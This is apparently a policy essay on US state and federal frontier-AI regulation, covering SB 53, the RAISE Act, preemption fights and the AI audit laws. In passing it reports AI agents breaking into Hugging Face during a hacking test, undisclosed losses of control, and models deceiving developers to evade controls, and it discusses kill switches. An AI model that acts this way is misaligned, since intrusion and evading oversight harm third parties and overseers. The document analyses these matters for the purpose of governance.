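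The accord's main achievement by early December was a timetable, since none of its deadlines had arrived when officials announced them. On paper, it covers more than Hassabis's review before release. Its controls apply during training as well as in use, and they are meant to detect models that get into other people's computers. Zuckerberg's company also signed, and he could still oppose a common regulator because each company sets up and pays for its own checks. This makes the accord easier to join, but it also makes it harder to rely on, because an auditor who finds something alarming reports it to the company's board, which decides what happens next.

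### Developers beyond the body's reach

Even a strong American body would have trouble getting developers in China to submit to it. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, they had no clear reason to do so, and the only inducement Hassabis had offered was access to the American market. China had called for a global AI organisation open to every country rather than one led by the United States.

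Hassabis answered that the rules could apply to every frontier-class model, "no matter their country of origin or whether they are open or closed". He also thought developers would want the prestige of being tested, and that an American framework could lead to shared international standards. For a company whose government objects to the tester, prestige is a weaker motive than access to the American market. If a Chinese company sells its model to American businesses, or an American cloud provider offers it to customers, the United States can ban those sales and the company will lose money.

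Open-weight models are harder to control. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run a copy. An American ban would discourage law-abiding companies from using an untested model, but it would not stop criminals or anyone abroad from using it. The developer also cannot withdraw the weights once others have copied them. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities. The newsletter in which Kahn assessed his proposal also reported on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that had "shocked the world".

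Testing the leading American models would still be worthwhile if they usually reach dangerous abilities first. Governments and companies would learn from the results what freely available models might soon be able to do, and would have some months to repair software or tighten controls on synthetic DNA. That would reduce the damage from misuse, but it would help much less if a developer abroad lost control of its own system. A slowdown confined to American companies would also give developers abroad time to catch up.

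A separate declaration in November had a wider range of signatories. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, the French company Mistral and Canada's Cohere, joined six governments in signing the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce these commitments. Neither the American nor the Chinese government had signed, and neither had Google, whose AI chief had called in July for standards that applied to everyone.

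## US states legislating while Washington resists

A state legislature, unlike an industry body, can bind developers that never agreed to its rules. California and New York have each passed a law on frontier AI, while the Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating it. States had earlier tried to make up for federal inaction on climate change, and analysts have had almost a decade to measure the results.

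### Climate policy after the Paris withdrawal

On 1 June 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, in which countries set their own targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions and report on their progress. The same day, the governors of California, New York and Washington State founded the US Climate Alliance. They promised to pursue the target the federal government was abandoning, which was to cut emissions 26 to 28% from 2005 levels by 2025. Four days later more than 1,200 mayors, governors, companies and universities published a declaration, "We Are Still In", which eventually had nearly 4,000 signatories.

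By 2025 the Alliance had 24 member governors. Their states had about 55% of the country's population and nearly 60% of its economic output, but only around two fifths of its emissions. Texas, which emits about twice as much carbon dioxide as California, never joined. America's Pledge, a project led by Michael Bloomberg and former California governor Jerry Brown, also counted cities and counties in states outside the Alliance, and in 2019 it put the whole coalition's share of emissions at 51%.

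The Alliance reported in 2025 that its members had cut their combined net emissions 24% below 2005 levels. National emissions had fallen by a little under a fifth. The members' policies probably explain part of the difference, but power companies were also replacing coal with cheaper gas and wind in states that had not joined. Many members also had climate policies long before they joined, including California, which passed its main climate law in 2006.

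Cities often did less than they had promised. Researchers at the Brookings Institution found in 2020 that only 45 of the 100 largest American cities had both an emissions target and an inventory to measure it against, and that about two thirds of those were behind schedule. The same year, Nathan Hultman and colleagues estimated in *Nature Communications* that US emissions could fall 37% below 2005 levels by 2030 if states, cities and companies greatly expanded their policies, and 49% if the federal government also took strong action. Hultman's team had worked with America's Pledge and had no obvious reason to understate what states and cities could do, but found a large gap that only the federal government could fill.

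California's influence on carmakers is the clearest case of a state changing what companies build. The Clean Air Act lets California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the national ones if the federal government grants a waiver, and other states may adopt California's limits. When the first Trump administration moved to weaken the national standards, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California in 2019 to keep cutting emissions from the cars they sold nationwide. The Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry into the four companies and dropped it a few months later. But in June 2025 Congress and Trump cancelled the waiver behind California's plan to phase out new petrol cars, and California sued.

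Partial coverage works better for climate change than for existential risk from AI, because every tonne of carbon dioxide that a state avoids emitting reduces the harm a little. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so one state has more direct authority over American frontier AI than 24 governors had over American emissions.

### What California requires

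California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute written specifically for frontier AI safety. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

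SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, defined as those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A catastrophe under this definition could be far smaller than an existential one.

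The statute's text, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives large developers four main duties:

- They must publish a framework explaining how they identify dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect unreleased models from theft and manage the dangers of models they use internally. They must then follow it.
- With each new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments and any part that outside evaluators played.
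- They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.
- They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but can publish less. Only the attorney general can sue to enforce these duties, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue.

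The strongest part of California's SB 53 is the duty to follow a published framework, because it turns a company's voluntary promise into a legal obligation. But the company decides what to promise, since the law sets no minimum level of safety. A developer may even weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law also gives no official the power to block a release or stop a training run, even if the developer's own risk summary is alarming.

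The law's definition of an incident is also narrow. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody died or was injured, so most of the definition did not apply. The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, so lawyers could argue over whether the company had to report the break-in.

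Legislators narrowed that definition before they passed the bill, a change that a California Legislature analysis lists among a series of concessions. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made the assessments of internal risk confidential. These concessions probably helped win over the governor, who had vetoed the earlier bill, but they also reduced what the public would learn.

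### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill as passed would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. She wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

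New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53. Large developers must publish and follow safety frameworks, but the state can't stop them from training or releasing a model. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, legislators adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King (2025) called these penalties "modest".

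New York is stricter in two ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, and the state's Department of Financial Services will run an office that can write further rules. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has more experience regulating powerful companies than California's emergency office.

Hochul said the New York and California laws created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind, Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Developers, whose lobbyists had pressed for a weaker bill, can comply with two similar laws more easily than two conflicting ones. But by copying California, New York gave up the part of its bill that could have kept a dangerous model off the market.

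### How Washington responded

Congress came close to blocking state AI laws before either governor had signed, but decided against it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on such laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin overstates the opposition, because the moratorium's leading supporter, Senator Ted Cruz, voted with the majority after a compromise collapsed.

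Trump then tried to achieve something similar without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Under the order, the attorney general had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Commerce Department had to list state laws that conflicted with federal policy and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump complained that different state laws made compliance harder for start-ups, that some laws put ideological bias into AI models, and that others reached beyond state borders.

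The administration also lobbied a Republican state directly. In Utah, state representative Doug Fiefia had introduced HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. It would also have required plans to protect children who use popular chatbots. A House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

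The bill died in the Utah Senate. The letter had no legal force, but Republican senators had little reason to quarrel with a Republican president over a bill that many of their constituents had never heard of. Defying the White House did not stop Fiefia from beating a sitting state senator in a June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, though voters may have had other reasons for choosing him. Keith reported that Fiefia plans to bring the bill back in the coming session.

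Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that mostly requires companies to give people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new act removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, because Polis had criticised the original act from the day he signed it and legislators had already delayed it. The original act did not address catastrophic risk, but its replacement may make legislators in other states wary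 of a federal suit.

### The FRONTIER Act and the 2026 elections

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft national law that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that it would turn the existing minimum into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. In a letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, opposed the override.

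Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Those areas cover most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act do. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate how people use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

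In exchange, developers would face much stronger federal powers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, which state attorneys general could help enforce. The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

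This would give the federal government the power that SB 53 and the RAISE Act lack. It would also replace improvised action, such as the export-control order that froze Anthropic's models in June, with a published procedure. Someone who cares mainly about extinction could reasonably give up two state transparency laws for a federal official who can stop a dangerous training run. The trade looks worse if that official answers to a president who has dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", as KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports. The official might never use the power, and the states would already have lost theirs.

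The elections of 3 November changed the bargaining. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. On 19 November Trahan released a revised outline that would let state laws stricter than the federal one stand, known as floor preemption. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes.

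The new majorities are not large enough to override a presidential veto, which takes two thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump might sign a bill that the whole industry supported, but companies have less reason to support one that leaves stricter state laws in place. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, neither Fiefia, EPIC's director Alan Butler, nor Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), expected a comprehensive law within a year, though Schruers thought Congress might do something smaller.

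The elections may matter sooner in the states than in Congress. Lau and colleagues count six governorships that Democrats took from Republicans, and new Democratic attorneys general in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. A state with a sympathetic governor and attorney general could copy SB 53 in 2027, before Congress settles the question.

### Two legal tests for a state AI law

Courts can strike down a state AI law if it burdens trade between states too heavily or if federal law displaces it, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt a state law explicitly, as the FRONTIER Act would. Judges can also infer preemption if a company cannot obey both the state and federal laws, if the state law obstructs the purpose of a federal one, or if federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law.

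SB 53 is fairly safe from preemption for now, because Congress has passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI that it could conflict with. An executive order can direct federal officials and sometimes withhold money, but it cannot repeal a state statute. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which existing federal law would preempt acts like Colorado's wherever they conflicted with it. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the FTC is right about Colorado, its argument applies poorly to SB 53, because the FTC is concerned with states that make companies alter what their models tell people, and SB 53 regulates what developers publish and report about risk.

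The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and the Supreme Court has long held that this limits how far states may burden trade, even where Congress has not acted. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), farmers challenged a California law that banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in cramped pens. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. The challengers argued that a state may not enforce a law that in practice controls business outside its borders.

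No justice accepted that as a general rule, because many state laws affect people elsewhere. The Constitution mainly forbids states from favouring their own businesses over outsiders. The farmers also relied on an older test, under which a court can strike down a law whose burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The test survived, but the farmers lost on this too, by 5 votes to 4. Some justices in the majority thought judges had no way to weigh the welfare of pigs against farmers' costs, while others thought the farmers had not shown a large enough burden.

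After *Ross*, Trump's complaint about laws that reach beyond state borders is weak against SB 53. The law mostly regulates Californian companies and does not favour them, and the reports it requires cost very little to write compared with training a frontier model. A law that could stop a training run would be easier to challenge, because customers everywhere would lose the product and a judge would have to weigh that loss against an uncertain reduction in the danger to Californians. California's case would be strongest if it regulated training inside the state or sales to its own residents, though a developer could avoid a rule on training by using a data centre in Texas. Its case would be much weaker against a company with no connection to California.

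### Testing grounds or a patchwork?

Fiefia defends state laws as "laboratories of democracy", in which states try different rules and Congress can later adopt those that work. The bills in Congress already define catastrophic risk much as California does, which gives this argument some support. Voters can also remove state legislators, which gives legislators a mandate that engineers at ACM or executives on an industry body lack.

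Schruers argues the industry's case for a single national rule. He says states could define AI products differently and impose conflicting duties, and that the cost would be heaviest for small businesses, some of which might withdraw from difficult states. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue as companies adopted AI faster. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions, and Broadband Breakfast notes that it has not been independently confirmed.

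The argument that state laws burden small businesses has little force against frontier safety laws. Start-ups rarely train models with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue. Trahan's office listed only three such laws, in California, New York and Illinois. A developer can satisfy both California's and New York's deadlines for reporting incidents by meeting the shorter one.

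The stronger objection is that one large state ends up governing everyone. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so if California forced a change, people in Ohio would get the changed model without having voted for anyone who demanded it. Defenders can answer that Congress can override California, and that people in other states have no vote over OpenAI's decisions either. Both replies are reasonable, but they justify a temporary role for California better than a permanent one.

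California benefits financially from the AI industry it is trying to regulate. The industry attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A state that depends on two companies for much of its revenue may hesitate to slow them down. But the attorney general still sued OpenAI, which suggests that some state officials are willing to act against these companies.

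Fiefia told the December panel that states should keep authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. His frontier bill was therefore a substitute for a national law he would have preferred. Butler similarly urged Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally.

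### Have developers changed their conduct?

So far there is little evidence that SB 53 has changed what developers build. California's legislators acknowledged in the act that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, but it had first published a voluntary safety policy in 2023. The law may have made such documents more consistent, and it made quarterly summaries of internal risk compulsory. Those summaries are confidential, and the state's first annual report on incidents is not due until 2027 and will leave out companies' names.

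The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording had been ambiguous. The law gave outsiders a legal standard to cite against OpenAI, but OpenAI had written that standard and could offer its own reading of it. There seems to be no public record of a penalty under SB 53 so far.

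California has made more progress with older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion in September and soon issued an investigative subpoena for more information, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). If his later count of undisclosed losses of control at OpenAI is right, the state, which can compel answers, learned more about them than journalists and rival companies had.

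Bonta's lawsuit of 16 November accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking California's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both laws are general and long predate frontier AI. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. If he wins, a court could control how the company tests dangerous models, which no official can do under SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would not obviously prevent such suits, because it preserves general state laws.

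A lawsuit is a poor way to prevent an irreversible disaster, because it begins after something has gone wrong and may take years. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that it had already strengthened its safeguards after the July attack. Even if its testing becomes safer, it will be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from California's suit and how much from the company's own alarm.

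States also control land use and electricity. Governor Hochul has put a moratorium on building data centres in New York, as Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. Unlike transparency laws, the moratorium affects the physical supply of computing power. But companies can build in another state, and the moratorium applies equally to data centres that run hospital software and those that train frontier models.

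### What cities can do

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta under oath. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports that, according to council speaker Julie Menin, all but Meta agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them. The council did subpoena SpaceXAI, which sent nobody. Three former employees of frontier developers also testified. One, Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, said he thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI.

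Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of a catastrophe, and none did. OpenAI's representative, Morgan Dwyer, said that a 1% chance would be as unacceptable as a 20% chance, and that companies should not train a model unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. Menin called her answer flippant. It may still be the most useful result of the hearing, because Dwyer stated under oath the standard that OpenAI claims to apply, and a state investigator could now ask the company to show its case that a particular model can be controlled.

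The council is considering bills that would make companies disclose information about their AI tools, require outside approval for AI systems in the city, and give whistleblowers a share of the fines. Dugan also mentions a proposed "kill switch" that the city would control. The disclosure rules could help residents judge the tools that landlords and employers use. A kill switch could at most cut off a service in New York, and the model would keep running on computers elsewhere.

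Cambridge could halt genetic research at Harvard in 1976 because the laboratories were inside its borders. The closest equivalent today would be a Californian city where a frontier developer has its offices, such as San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. But San Francisco cannot do the same to OpenAI, because California's SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. California's legislators objected when Congress tried to take away the states' power over AI, although they had already placed a similar restriction on their own cities.

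An earlier AI law in New York City suggests that cities also struggle with enforcement. Since 2023 the city has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish independent bias audits of those tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found audit reports from only 18. Employers could decide whether the law covered their software, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it. A city that wanted more influence over developers could instead buy AI only from companies that promise to tell it promptly about intrusions and losses of control.

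## California's registered AI auditors

California has begun regulating AI auditors before requiring frontier developers to hire any, whereas New York City began by requiring audits of hiring software. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws, neither of which requires developers to buy an audit. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors. Under SB 813, private assessors of AI systems can choose to seek state credentials as independent verification organisations.

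California's two new AI laws still allow a frontier developer to assess its own work, although Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, said that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

Legislators had previously tried to require audits directly. An early version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year, and bills on chatbots and health care contained similar duties. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found in *SB 813* (2026) that none of these requirements had become law. Trade associations had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no agreed procedures and no rules for auditors' conduct. The committee concluded that California first had to settle who could audit and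 how to hold them accountable. An article on Mondaq reports that the state has since required one kind of AI audit, for the safety of children who use companion chatbots, but that duty does not concern catastrophic risk.

### What auditors must do

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state AI law. An audit of whether OpenAI follows its published safety framework would probably count, because SB 53 legally requires the company to follow it. A test of whether a model can help design a pathogen might not count if nobody presents it as a compliance check. Some of the most important work on frontier models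 could therefore fall outside the register.

Auditors who register must tell the agency which California laws they audit under and describe their qualifications and procedures. They must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. According to another article on Mondaq, each report must cover the audit's scope and limits, its results, remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. The auditor signs the report and gives it to the company.

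AB 1405 also contains rules on independence:

- An auditor may not audit a company if it has a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
- It may not evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at that company in the previous 12 months.
- Auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are taking part in the audit.
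- Audit firms may not retaliate against employees who blow the whistle.

Licensed accountants in good standing can meet some of these rules by following their own profession's rules. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which may investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The agency estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

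To earn the higher credential under SB 813, an auditor must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), leaves the detailed criteria to the agency, which must consider applicants' technical staff, conflicts of interest and freedom from control by the companies they assess. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an auditor and consider cybersecurity lapses as possible grounds. Such lapses could expose a frontier developer's secrets even if the developer's own systems were secure.

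Each approved organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but does not have to report what it found wrong with any model. It could therefore give a developer an alarming assessment that the state never hears about, unless SB 53 requires the developer to report the danger.

### How an audit affects liability

A developer has a legal reason to buy an audit voluntarily. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes the fact of an audit under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The exact meaning of that phrase is unclear, but Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. If a developer's AI agent corrupted a hospital's records, for example, the developer could cite its audit as evidence of reasonable care, and the hospital could reply that the auditor never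 looked at agents.

An audit could also help the hospital. The report must describe deficiencies, so a plaintiff who obtains it can show which faults the developer knew about and did not fix. Some company lawyers might therefore advise against commissioning an audit, especially as SB 813 also says that failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. The threat of a lawsuit also gives a company little reason to spend money on preventing a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth or leave nobody to sue.

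### From regulatory markets to a voluntary credential

SB 813 grew out of a more ambitious idea. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued that governments lacked the expertise and speed to regulate AI in detail, while companies that regulated themselves answered to nobody. They proposed that governments create a market for regulation, which would work like this:

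1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to secure that outcome.
3. It requires companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but lets them choose which one.
4. The private regulators set rules for their clients and check compliance. They compete to find methods that work better or cost less.
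5. The government monitors the results, and takes away the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

Private regulators would have a commercial reason to invest in new testing methods, and officials would not have to understand every method as long as they could measure the outcome. But companies would often prefer the most lenient regulator, so the scheme would work only if the government could tell which ones are lenient.

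That is feasible for car crashes, which officials can count. It is much harder for existential risk, because a careless regulator's clients may look as safe as everyone else's until a catastrophe happens. A government could instead measure, for example, how often AI agents escape from test environments. It could also give each private regulator a model with a hidden fault and see which ones find it. This would expose incompetent regulators, but a competent one could still be lenient with a paying client.

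The first version of SB 813, from 2025, would have given developers a strong commercial incentive to pay for certification of their AI systems. Private organisations would have certified the systems, and certification would have given developers a legal presumption in their favour in some civil cases, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. However, a lenient certifier could have sold developers help defending against claims from people their products had injured.

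By January 2026 the bill relied instead on a new state commission, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The bill's sponsor was Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification. Under the June version, the commission would have had seven members and written two sets of standards, one for testing whether an AI system met California's legal requirements and the other for testing whether it went substantially beyond them.

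The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven-member commission could have the expertise to judge standards for fields as different as health care, finance and cybersecurity. TechNet, a trade association, warned that Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own schemes and that developers might face incompatible standards. The final version of the bill dropped the commission and both sets of standards. It required the agency to consider existing standards and consult working groups, whose members must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The state senate approved it 37 to 0.

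SB 813 keeps mainly one part of Clark and Hadfield's market, the licensing of private assessors. It does not set an outcome for them to secure, and no company has to hire one. Those omissions probably made the bill easier to pass, but they also leave it putting little pressure on a reluctant developer.

### The governor's order and the November report

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) to speed up their implementation. The order requires the Government Operations Agency to publish the criteria for independent verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline, and to open the register by 1 December 2027, 13 months early. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029, because a governor cannot change a statute by executive order.

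The order also told the agency to consult national experts on whether four changes to the law would be feasible and effective:

- placing independent verification organisations inside large frontier developers to conduct periodic audits and evaluations
- having independent assessors verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an independent verification organisation would keep testing
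- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include more losses of control.

A law requiring embedded assessors could go well beyond the voluntary arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic. The legislature could decide which staff and records the assessors can access, and the company could not withdraw that access unless the law changed.

Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised the agency. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026) summarised their recommendations, some of which went beyond the order. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and use. It would also have the power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors.

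Licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials could order a developer to shut down a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The developer would have to obey while challenging the order in court, unless a judge suspended it. The power would help only with models on computers the developer controls, not with copies that had already spread elsewhere.

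These proposals would restore the public standards that legislators removed from SB 813 and require independent testing, which SB 813 left voluntary. They have no legal force yet. From 7 December, legislators could introduce bills to enact them, but Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, would decide whether to sign those bills. Congress could also block them, because the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding new audit duties. By early December the agency had not opened the register or approved any organisation, and its criteria were not due for another five months.

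### Illinois makes developers pay for audits

Illinois has gone further than California with SB 315, which its legislature passed in May 2026. The law mostly copies SB 53, but from 2028 it also requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

As passed, the bill gives auditors access to all materials they reasonably need. In their report, they must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any important departures, assess its internal controls and disclose their own conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the report, and the developer must publish a summary. California's registered auditors, by contrast, report to the company that hired them.

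The two states' laws could strengthen each other. Illinois will create paying customers for auditors before California's ban on unregistered auditors takes effect, and a developer might well choose one with California's credential. But Illinois does not require that credential, so a developer could also choose a firm that California has not examined.

Other legislatures may follow. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". The draft national law that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have required large developers to hire a federally licensed verification organisation twice a year. The idea of outside audits has supporters in both parties in Congress, though they disagree about whether states should be allowed to act on it.

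### What financial auditing teaches

American public companies have had to publish independently audited accounts since the 1930s, and they pay the auditors themselves. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, including consulting. Enron's chief accountant had once worked for Andersen. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt in partnerships, and Enron collapsed in December 2001. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then clients had left and the firm had nearly ceased to exist.

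Economists had hoped that an auditor would protect its reputation, because losing investors' trust would cost it far more than losing one client. Enron provided only about half of 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have afforded to lose the account. The Houston partners who handled it had much more at stake. An auditor that specialised in frontier AI would be in the partners' position, because it would have perhaps half a dozen possible clients.

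Some assessors already feel this pressure. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of computing credits given by OpenAI when it investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. Nothing suggests that the gift changed METR's findings, but an investigator that needs such support from the company it is investigating is not fully independent.

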